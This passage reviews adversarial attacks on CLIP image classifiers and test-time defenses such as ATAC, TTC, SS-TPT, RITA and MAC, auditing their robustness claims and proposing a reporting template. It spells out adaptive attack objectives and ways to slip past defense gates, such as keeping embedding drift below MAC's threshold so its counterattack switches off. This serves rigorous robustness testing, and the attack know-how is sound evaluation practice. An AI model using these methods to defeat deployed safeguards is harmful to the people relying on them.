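The second strategy, called Avoid, tries to fool plain CLIP while keeping the score low:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(f(x+\delta),y)-\lambda s$$

Both attacks use λ = 1 and ten steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255. Su and Balogh describe them as using EoT, but ATAC's five views are fixed, so the attacker has no random draws to average and only needs to compute the gradient through all five views.

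They ran the same two strategies against TTC. In that case Lure lowers the drift ratio to trigger the counterattack, while Avoid raises it. The results on six datasets were:

| Dataset | ATAC: PGD | ATAC: Lure | ATAC: Avoid | TTC: PGD | TTC: Lure | TTC: Avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 86.27% | 5.83% | 11.25% | 9.06% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
| Caltech256 | 90.86% | 15.83% | 47.50% | 27.25% | 4.58% | 8.75% |
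| Pets | 87.46% | 10.83% | 45.83% | 24.64% | 0.00% | 1.67% |
| Cars | 70.80% | 4.17% | 18.33% | 12.84% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| EuroSAT | 66.57% | 6.25% | 9.17% | 13.57% | 0.83% | 1.67% |
| DTD | 76.06% | 3.33% | 15.42% | 11.40% | 0.42% | 0.83% |
| Average as printed | 76.67% | 7.21% | 24.25% | 16.46% | 1.28% | 2.78% |
| Average of the rows above | 79.67% | 7.71% | 24.58% | 16.46% | 1.11% | 2.43% |

ATAC loses about nine-tenths of its measured accuracy under Lure and more than two-thirds under Avoid. The printed averages differ slightly from those computed from the rows, but not enough to change the result.

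#### How many images?

Su and Balogh don't state the sample size for these attacks, but it was most likely 240 images per dataset, or 1,440 in total. Every adaptive score is a multiple of 1/240 after rounding. For example, 0.42% is one image in 240, 5.83% is 14 and 47.50% is 114. The PGD scores match those from the main experiments, so they come from larger samples.

With 240 images, the standard error of a single score is at most about 3.2 points. The standard error of the averages is about 0.7 points under Lure and 1.1 under Avoid. Sampling error therefore can't explain ATAC's collapse, but it makes small differences between single datasets unreliable.

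The settings for TTC's adaptive test list a counterattack budget of 2/255, while the PGD comparison used 4/255. If the defense itself ran at 2/255 in the adaptive test, part of TTC's drop comes from weakening the defense.

#### Is the remaining accuracy meaningful?

Su and Balogh call ATAC's remaining robustness nontrivial. They point out that it is well above TTC's and that the attack takes longer, at 0.65 seconds per image compared with 0.15 for TTC.

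ATAC compares well with TeCoA and PMG-AFT, two CLIP models adversarially trained at 4/255. On the same six datasets, those models average 6.8% and 7.6% accuracy under ordinary PGD, while ATAC averages 7.7% under Lure without any training. ATAC's clean accuracy averages 57.3%, compared with 32.5% for TeCoA and 34.1% for PMG-AFT. If the 7.7% held up under stronger attacks, ATAC would be a real improvement on both models.

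But there is little reason to expect it would hold up. Ten steps from a single random start is a short search, and Su and Balogh report no restarts or other values of λ. At 0.65 seconds for ten steps, a search with 100 steps and ten restarts would take about 65 seconds per image, or a little over four hours for 240 images. That is practical for a tester and nearly as practical for an attacker.

They also report the two strategies separately. Combining the strategies image by image, and including the clean images, could only lower Lure's result or leave it unchanged.

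#### Why Avoid does worse than Lure

The Avoid attack is weak, even though an image that passes the gate is classified by plain CLIP alone. Su and Balogh attribute this to a conflict between the attack's two goals. Raising the loss pushes the embedding further from the correct class, which makes the drifts agree more and so raises the score that the attack is meant to lower.

The weighting probably makes this conflict worse. The loss depends on cosines divided by the temperature of 0.01, so a shift of 0.1 in the gap between two cosines can change it by as much as 10, while the score can't exceed 1. With λ = 1, the attack can therefore increase its objective much more by raising the loss than by lowering the score, even after CLIP has misclassified the image.

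A better version would stop raising the loss once CLIP is wrong by a small margin κ:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\max\Big(z_y-\max_{j\ne y}z_j,\;-\kappa\Big)-\lambda s$$

Here z_y is the correct class's logit. Once a wrong class leads by more than κ, the first term is constant and further steps only try to lower the score. If the lead falls back below κ, the first term becomes active again. The early-stopped attack suggests that this objective would help, since it cut ATAC's accuracy by 27 points just by stopping sooner, without using the gate.

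The choice of strategy also depends on the gate. With Malik and colleagues' gate, the two aims may support each other, because a perturbation whose effect survives the noise fools CLIP more reliably and may also reduce the embedding's drift. Testing this would require averaging over noise draws at the defender's noise strength.

### CLIP-MAD: one attack for many gates

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports that six recent test-time defenses for CLIP "fail under basic adaptive attacks" and attributes the failures to a shared assumption. Each defense assumes that some measurement differs between clean and attacked images, and uses that measurement to decide whether to keep or change the original model's prediction.

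The proposed attack, CLIP-MAD (for "Manipulating Assumed Difference"), produces adversarial images that break this assumption. It saves time by not computing full gradients, and it can be added to existing attacks. According to the abstract, it markedly reduces the robustness of several test-time defenses across 13 datasets.

The abstract doesn't name the six defenses, specify whether any of them tunes prompts, or give accuracy figures. The shared assumption it describes fits TTC, ATAC and a gated version of R-TPT, but not R-TPT or TAPT as originally designed, since both adapt to every image without first deciding whether it was attacked. The abstract alone is therefore no evidence against the original R-TPT and TAPT, but it is a good reason to run an adaptive attack on any version that adds a gate.

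## Judging a published robustness claim

Papers on new defenses usually give one robust accuracy in the main table and describe the attack used to measure it in an appendix. One of the defenses below keeps 45.2% accuracy under its paper's main attack and 17.5% under another attack in the same paper. Readers need to know which attack produced each figure before comparing two of them.

### Reading the attack section

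The details are usually in the implementation notes, the table captions and the supplement. It helps to go through them in this order:

1. Find the model whose gradients the attacker used. A phrase such as "generated on the original CLIP model" means that the attack left out the defense. If the paper only refers to an earlier paper's protocol, look up that protocol.
2. Find the prompts in the attack's loss. Against a defense that tunes prompts at test time, the attacker may have used the starting prompt, the tuned prompt held fixed, or the tuned prompt along with its dependence on the image.
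3. Write down the budget, the number and size of the steps, and the number of restarts. A pixel that starts at one end of the allowed range may have to reach the other end, so the steps should add up to at least 2ε.
4. Check that the attack brings undefended CLIP close to zero.
5. If the defense makes random choices, find out how many draws the attacker averaged at each step.
6. Compare the adaptive attack with the plain one. It should lower accuracy at least as much.
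7. Check which defense the adaptive attack targeted. A column headed "adaptive" may contain images made against the new defense and then shown to all its competitors.

### Four defenses from 2026

Three of the four defenses compared here tune text prompts for each test image. SS-TPT (Kim and Um, 2026) makes 15 augmented views of the image and scores each one. A view scores well if mild alterations hardly change its prediction and if its embedding lies close to those of the other views. The scores guide the prompt update and weight the final vote.

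*Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (Hai, Wang and Wei, 2026) presents A-TPT, which uses attention maps to identify the parts of an image that most influence the encoder. A-TPT is designed to protect those parts when it creates views of the image, and it gives more weight to views with smooth attention maps.

RITA, from *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), treats the views of a test image as one set of points and each class's text embeddings as another. It uses optimal transport to pick the class whose points match the views at the lowest total distance. It also stores confident views from earlier test images and compares new images with them.

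MAC, from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, moves embeddings away from where the attacker put them, without tuning any prompts. TTC uses the same kind of counterattack, but MAC applies it to two views and adjusts the strength for each.

| | SS-TPT | A-TPT | RITA | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model behind the main attack | CLIP without the defense (R-TPT's protocol) | apparently CLIP without the defense | CLIP without the defense | CLIP without the defense |
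| Budget and PGD steps | 1/255, 7 steps (ResNet50); 4/255, 100 steps (ViT) | 1/255, 1 step (ResNet50); 4/255, 100 steps (ViT) | 1/255 and 4/255, 7 steps | 4/255, 10 steps (ResNet50) or 100 steps (ViT) |
| Runs per image | one | not stated | not stated | one |
| AutoAttack | yes | none reported | yes | yes |
| Adaptive attack | through the whole defense | none reported | accounts for the augmentations; few details | through the whole defense, with a crude gradient |
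| Random draws per step | 10 | – | not stated | one set of two views |
| Accuracy, plain PGD → adaptive | 81.0 → 69.3% (Caltech101); 34.6 → 22.1% (DTD) | – | 52.7 → 53.4% (eight datasets) | 45.2 → 17.5% (ten datasets) |

All four headline figures come from attacks that were not adapted to the defense. Zhu and colleagues call this threat model realistic, but what real attackers know is disputed. The adaptive tests show how the defense performs if an attacker knows more.

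A-TPT's 45.7% on eight datasets with ViT-B/16 is the hardest figure to interpret because no result under an adaptive attack is reported with it. Hai and colleagues also report three other attacks on Flowers and DTD and label the results ViT-B/32. But R-TPT's scores there under FGSM, the single-step attack, are 49.2% and 32.5%, exactly the figures Sheng and colleagues published, apparently for a ResNet50 encoder with a perturbation budget of 1/255. The three attacks probably used a different encoder and a smaller budget than the caption suggests.

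(Anyone building an adaptive attack on A-TPT should check the code. With the printed settings, the heavier alteration, 0.8 instead of 0.2, goes to the regions that the method is meant to protect.)

### Adaptive tests that lowered the score

Kim and Um deserve credit for a real adaptive test. Their attacker maximizes the loss of SS-TPT's final prediction, differentiates through the whole procedure, uses BPDA for steps without a usable gradient and averages ten random draws per step. The results with a ResNet50 encoder at 1/255 are:

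| Defense | Caltech101, plain PGD | Caltech101, attack on SS-TPT | DTD, plain PGD | DTD, attack on SS-TPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote over views | 67.9% | 66.9% | 25.8% | 20.0% |
| TTC | 47.4% | 54.5% | 15.2% | 15.8% |
| R-TPT | 69.3% | 66.2% | 27.1% | 18.9% |
| SS-TPT | 81.0% | 69.3% | 34.6% | 22.1% |

SS-TPT's lead over a plain vote shrinks from 13.1 to 2.4 points on Caltech101 and from 8.8 to 2.1 on DTD. If the tests used all 2,465 Caltech101 images and all 1,692 DTD images, and the two methods' scores are treated as independent, the 95% intervals for the remaining leads are about ±2.6 and ±2.7 points. Comparing the methods image by image could narrow these intervals, but the published averages don't allow that.

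TTC does better under this attack than under plain PGD, probably because the attacker made the images against SS-TPT and then tested every defense on them. If so, SS-TPT's lead counts in its favor, since it alone faced an attack designed for it. Nobody would have attacked the plain vote directly, so its accuracy under a direct attack could be lower than 66.9%.

The attack's search was short. Its seven steps of 0.25/255 add up to 1.75/255, less than the 2/255 needed to cross the allowed perturbation range, and plain PGD with these settings left undefended CLIP with 5.2% accuracy on Caltech101. SS-TPT also tunes its prompt with one step of Adam, and Adam's first step is an almost flat function of the gradient it receives. Unless the attacker replaced that step with a smooth one, the attack's gradient contained almost no information about how the image changes the prompt.

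A stronger test is feasible. At Kim and Um's timing of 0.74 seconds per prediction, a test with 100 steps and ten draws would take at least 12 minutes per image, or about 41 hours for 200 images.

#### MAC's accuracy under an attack on MAC

MAC loses about three-fifths of its measured accuracy in its own adaptive test, which runs the full defense at each of 100 attack steps. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* emphasizes that MAC still beats TTC, 17.5% to 2.4%. R-TPT scores 36.2% on the same images, but the attacker made those images to fool MAC, so the higher score doesn't establish that R-TPT is more robust.

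An attack not designed for the defense lowers accuracy nearly as much as an adaptive one. DI, which randomly resizes the image, reduces accuracy to 21.3% for MAC and 20.8% for R-TPT. Under plain PGD, MAC leads R-TPT by 45.2% to 37.5%, but most of that lead comes from perturbations that fail when the image shifts slightly.

Even 17.5% is probably too high. The attack includes MAC's gate when it runs the defense, but not when it computes gradients. MAC alters each view slightly and measures how far its embedding moves, as a distance d relative to the length of the original embedding. It then scales the counterattack by

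$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-0.7)/0.01}}$$

The weight rises from 0.7% at d = 0.65 to 99.3% at d = 0.75, so this "soft" weight is almost a switch. An attacker who keeps d below 0.65 for both views turns the counterattack off and faces an ordinary vote over them.

The adaptive attack treats the whole defense as the identity function when it computes gradients, so those gradients don't steer it toward a lower d. A natural next test would be to attack the assumed difference between clean and attacked images, as in CLIP-MAD.

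### Warning signs

#### An adaptive attack weaker than the plain one

Zhu and colleagues tested RITA with more kinds of attack than most papers do. Average accuracy on eight datasets with ViT-B/16 at 1/255 was:

| Attack | R-TPT | RITA |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 52.6% | 55.4% |
| Adaptive (accounts for augmentations) | 50.6% | 53.4% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.5% | 52.7% |
| FGSM, 1 step | 48.2% | 50.5% |
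| DI | 44.2% | 46.2% |

AutoAttack does the least damage, and one gradient step does more damage than seven. This is nearly the reverse of the order one would expect from attacks on the defended model, but it is consistent with adversarial images made on plain CLIP. R-TPT's own FGSM results showed the same pattern. TAPT's "defense-aware" attack was also weaker than the plain attack.

The adaptive result therefore gives no reason to trust the 52.7%. The published tables still provide a tighter bound if we take the lowest score on each dataset. The lowest score comes from the adaptive attack on DTD (37.6%) and from DI on the other seven datasets, and the average of these eight scores is 45.9%.

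Readers also can't use the undefended row to check the attack's strength, because the row may come from the wrong model. In the ViT-B/16 tables, undefended CLIP's clean accuracy averages 53.2%, and all eight scores are within 0.1 points of those that Kim and Um list for a ResNet50 encoder.

#### Robust accuracy above clean accuracy

By definition, robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy. With the larger ViT-L/14 encoder, MAC correctly labels 28.0% of clean aircraft pictures and 31.3% of attacked ones. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* calls this a sign of "exceptional robustness".

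On 3,333 test images, the difference is about 110 images, too many to attribute to chance. The model mislabeled at least that many when they were clean but labeled them correctly after an attack. The perturbation probably leaked information about the correct label, as it did for ATAC. This test supports a robust accuracy of at most 28.0%, and only if no better attack exists.

An average can hide this sign. Across all eight datasets in that test, MAC averages 61.4% on attacked images and 67.3% on clean ones, which looks unremarkable, so it is more informative to compare the two figures for each dataset.

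#### Accuracy that survives huge budgets

ATAC's 95.05% accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 127.5/255 is an extreme case, because an attacker with that budget can turn every picture grey. The robustness tables for the four defenses here stop at 4/255, so they can't reveal this fault. RITA's accuracy falls from 52.7% at 1/255 to 35.0% at 4/255, but this shows only that larger perturbations transfer better. The grey image test would take only minutes for each defense.

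#### Simple filters that appear to defend

If blurring an image restores much of CLIP's accuracy, the attacker most likely didn't account for the blur. *Backdoor as Probe* lists 43.2% on ImageNet for a baseline labeled LPF. If that stands for low-pass filter, which blurs an image by removing fine detail, the figure is a reason to examine the attack used for the whole table.

A low-pass filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbors. If the filter averages each neighboring pair in a row of pixels, an attacker who ignores it might add +4 and −4 to alternating pixels, and the filter would cancel every change. An attacker who accounts for the filter can instead add +4 to a whole stretch of pixels, and the change passes through intact.

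Including the filter is easy because it is linear. If K is the matrix that blurs the image and F is the classifier, then

$$\nabla_x L\big(F(Kx),y\big)=K^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(F(z),y\big)\Big|_{z=Kx}$$

The blur's gradient is exact and takes almost no extra time to compute, so an attacker doesn't need to approximate it. The blur does remove fine patterns from the attack, which may make the attack slightly harder. A tester can measure how much by attacking CLIP with the blur in place. If accuracy then falls close to zero, the other defenses in the table also need attacks that include them.

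### Fair baselines

A robust accuracy of 45% could come from the new method, from averaging over views, or from the encoder. Separating these effects requires three comparisons under equally strong attacks. The first two compare the defended model with the underlying model alone and with the same underlying model using a plain vote over views. The third compares an adversarially trained encoder with and without the defense.

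The plain vote already accounts for most of the measured gain in several tests:

| Test, plain PGD | No defense | Plain vote | R-TPT | New defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SS-TPT, ResNet50, 1/255 | 0.8% | 34.2% | 40.4% | 46.8% |
| SS-TPT, ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 0.0% | 20.0% | 39.1% | 41.1% |
| A-TPT, ViT-B/16, 4/255 | 0.0% | 31.9% | 39.9% | 45.7% |
| RITA, ViT-B/32, 1/255 | 4.7% | 48.3% | 47.9% | 49.7% |
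| RITA, ViT-B/32, 4/255 | 0.3% | 32.0% | 31.4% | 32.9% |

(The vote in the A-TPT row averages only the views on which CLIP is most certain, after prompt tuning.)

RITA's prompts, transport step and stored views add 0.9 to 1.4 points to a plain vote. SS-TPT adds much more, but in its ablation most of the gain comes from weighting the views' votes, which raises accuracy from 40.8% to 45.5%. Using the same weighting scores to guide the prompt update raises it to 46.8%.

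The baseline also needs the same resources as the new defense. The vote scores 67.9% on Caltech101 with 15 augmented views and 74.8% with 63, so a comparison with too few views exaggerates the gain. RITA's stored views give it information from other test images, although Zhu and colleagues state that every method handles each image independently. Attackers could also exploit the stored views by submitting images designed to corrupt the labels of later ones.

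Competing defenses should run as their designers intended. Kim and Um switched off TAPT's adversarially tuned starting prompts so that no method had prior training, and TAPT then scored 11.4% at 4/255. That is a reasonable test of adaptation alone, but weak evidence of how TAPT would perform when deployed normally. The comparison between MAC and TTC is more reliable. MAC's default counterattack budget is twice TTC's, but when both use a budget of 4/255 on ViT-B/32, MAC still leads 33.7% to 6.8%.

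#### Testing on an adversarially trained encoder

Ordinary CLIP has so little robustness that almost any disturbance of the attack looks like a large gain. A hardened encoder is a stricter test because the defense has to add to robustness that already exists. Kim and Um ran SS-TPT on TeCoA at 4/255. Zhu and colleagues ran RITA on TeCoA, PMG-AFT and FARE, a third adversarially fine-tuned version of CLIP, probably at 1/255. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under attack:

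| Encoder | Alone | Plain vote | R-TPT | New defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA (SS-TPT test) | 32.3%, 11.6% | 27.4%, 17.4% | 27.9%, 17.5% | 28.1%, 18.1% |
| TeCoA (RITA test) | 35.2%, 23.8% | 35.1%, 30.9% | 35.3%, 31.1% | 36.1%, 31.7% |
| PMG-AFT (RITA test) | 36.5%, 26.1% | 35.5%, 31.5% | 35.2%, 31.4% | 36.6%, 32.6% |
| FARE (RITA test) | 46.4%, 23.3% | 45.6%, 39.9% | 45.4%, 40.0% | 46.8%, 41.0% |

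The new defense beats the plain vote by 0.7 to 1.1 points on every encoder. The vote itself gains 5.4 to 16.6 points, but the attacker most likely targeted each encoder without the vote, so this gain may only reflect perturbations that don't transfer to altered views. The gain would be impressive if it survived an attack on the vote.

A fair test would compare the encoder alone under AutoAttack with the full system under an adaptive attack. When Croce, Gowal and colleagues did this in 2022 for ordinary image classifiers, none of the five defenses built on robust models improved on the underlying model.

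R-TPT's supplement makes the opposite mistake by attacking ordinary CLIP and testing a hardened encoder on the resulting images. In Hai and colleagues' comparison with adversarially trained models, FARE's accuracy falls only 1.9 points under attack, from 42.2% to 40.3%, which ties it with A-TPT. Kim and Um similarly compare SS-TPT's 45.8% with 46.4% for APT on a TeCoA encoder, which loses only 0.1 points under attack. They took the APT results from Sheng and colleagues.

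Such small losses suggest that the attacks barely tested the hardened models. FARE lost 23.1 points in the RITA test, where the attacker apparently did target it. The comparisons overstate the robustness of both the test-time defenses and the adversarially trained models, so they can't establish that a test-time defense matches adversarial training.

### Counting the survivors

Suppose a tester runs two attacks on the same 1,000 images. Attack A leaves 450 with the correct label and attack B leaves 430:

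| | Correct under B | Wrong under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct under A | 310 | 140 | 450 |
| Wrong under A | 120 | 430 | 550 |
| Total | 430 | 570 | 1,000 |

The defense labels only 310 images correctly under both attacks, so the robust accuracy to report is 31.0%. Images that it mislabels without any attack also count as failures.

Readers can't tell from published averages that 310 images survive both attacks. Averages of 45.0% and 43.0% show only that between 0 and 430 images do, so the best available upper bound is 43.0%. If a paper releases the result for each image under each attack, others can compute the true overlap and add their own attacks to the count.

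The 95% interval for a share p of n images is approximately

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.310\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.310\times0.690}{1000}}=0.310\pm0.029$$

so the tester reports 31.0%, plus or minus 2.9 points. With 200 images the margin would be 6.4 points. The interval covers only the luck of which images ended up in the sample. A stronger attack could push the result well below 28.1%.

Comparing two defenses on the same images gives a much narrower interval than comparing two separate percentages. Suppose defense X keeps 310 images and defense Y keeps 290, with 40 that only X gets right and 20 that only Y does. The difference is 2.0 points. Treating the samples as independent gives a margin of 4.0 points, while counting only the 60 images on which they disagree gives about 1.5:

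$$1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{40+20-(40-20)^2/1000}}{1000}\approx0.015$$

Testing a randomized defense takes one more step. Suppose the defense labels an image correctly on 90% of its random draws, whatever the attacker does. If the tester runs ten attacks with one draw each, the defense labels the image correctly in all ten only 35% of the time. The tester should instead save the finished image from each attack, use one set of draws to find the most damaging one, and classify that image again with fresh draws. The image then counts as 0.9, its true chance of being labeled correctly.

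### A reporting template

A paper can give all the information needed for this kind of audit in one short table:

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Defended model | encoder, weights, prompts, number of views, running time per image |
| Attacker's knowledge | which parts of the defense the attack includes, and which prompts its loss uses |
| Search | budget in units of 1/255, loss, steps, step size, restarts |
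| Gradients | steps with a substitute gradient, the substitute used, random draws per step |
| Baselines under equally strong attacks | the underlying model, a plain vote with the same views, a hardened encoder with and without the defense |
| Checks | undefended accuracy, results at larger budgets, the grey image |
| Each attack's result | clean accuracy, then accuracy under plain PGD, DI, AutoAttack and the adaptive attack, for each dataset |
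| Main result | share of images that survive every attack, number of images, 95% interval |
| Released files | code, finished adversarial images, the result for each image under each attack |
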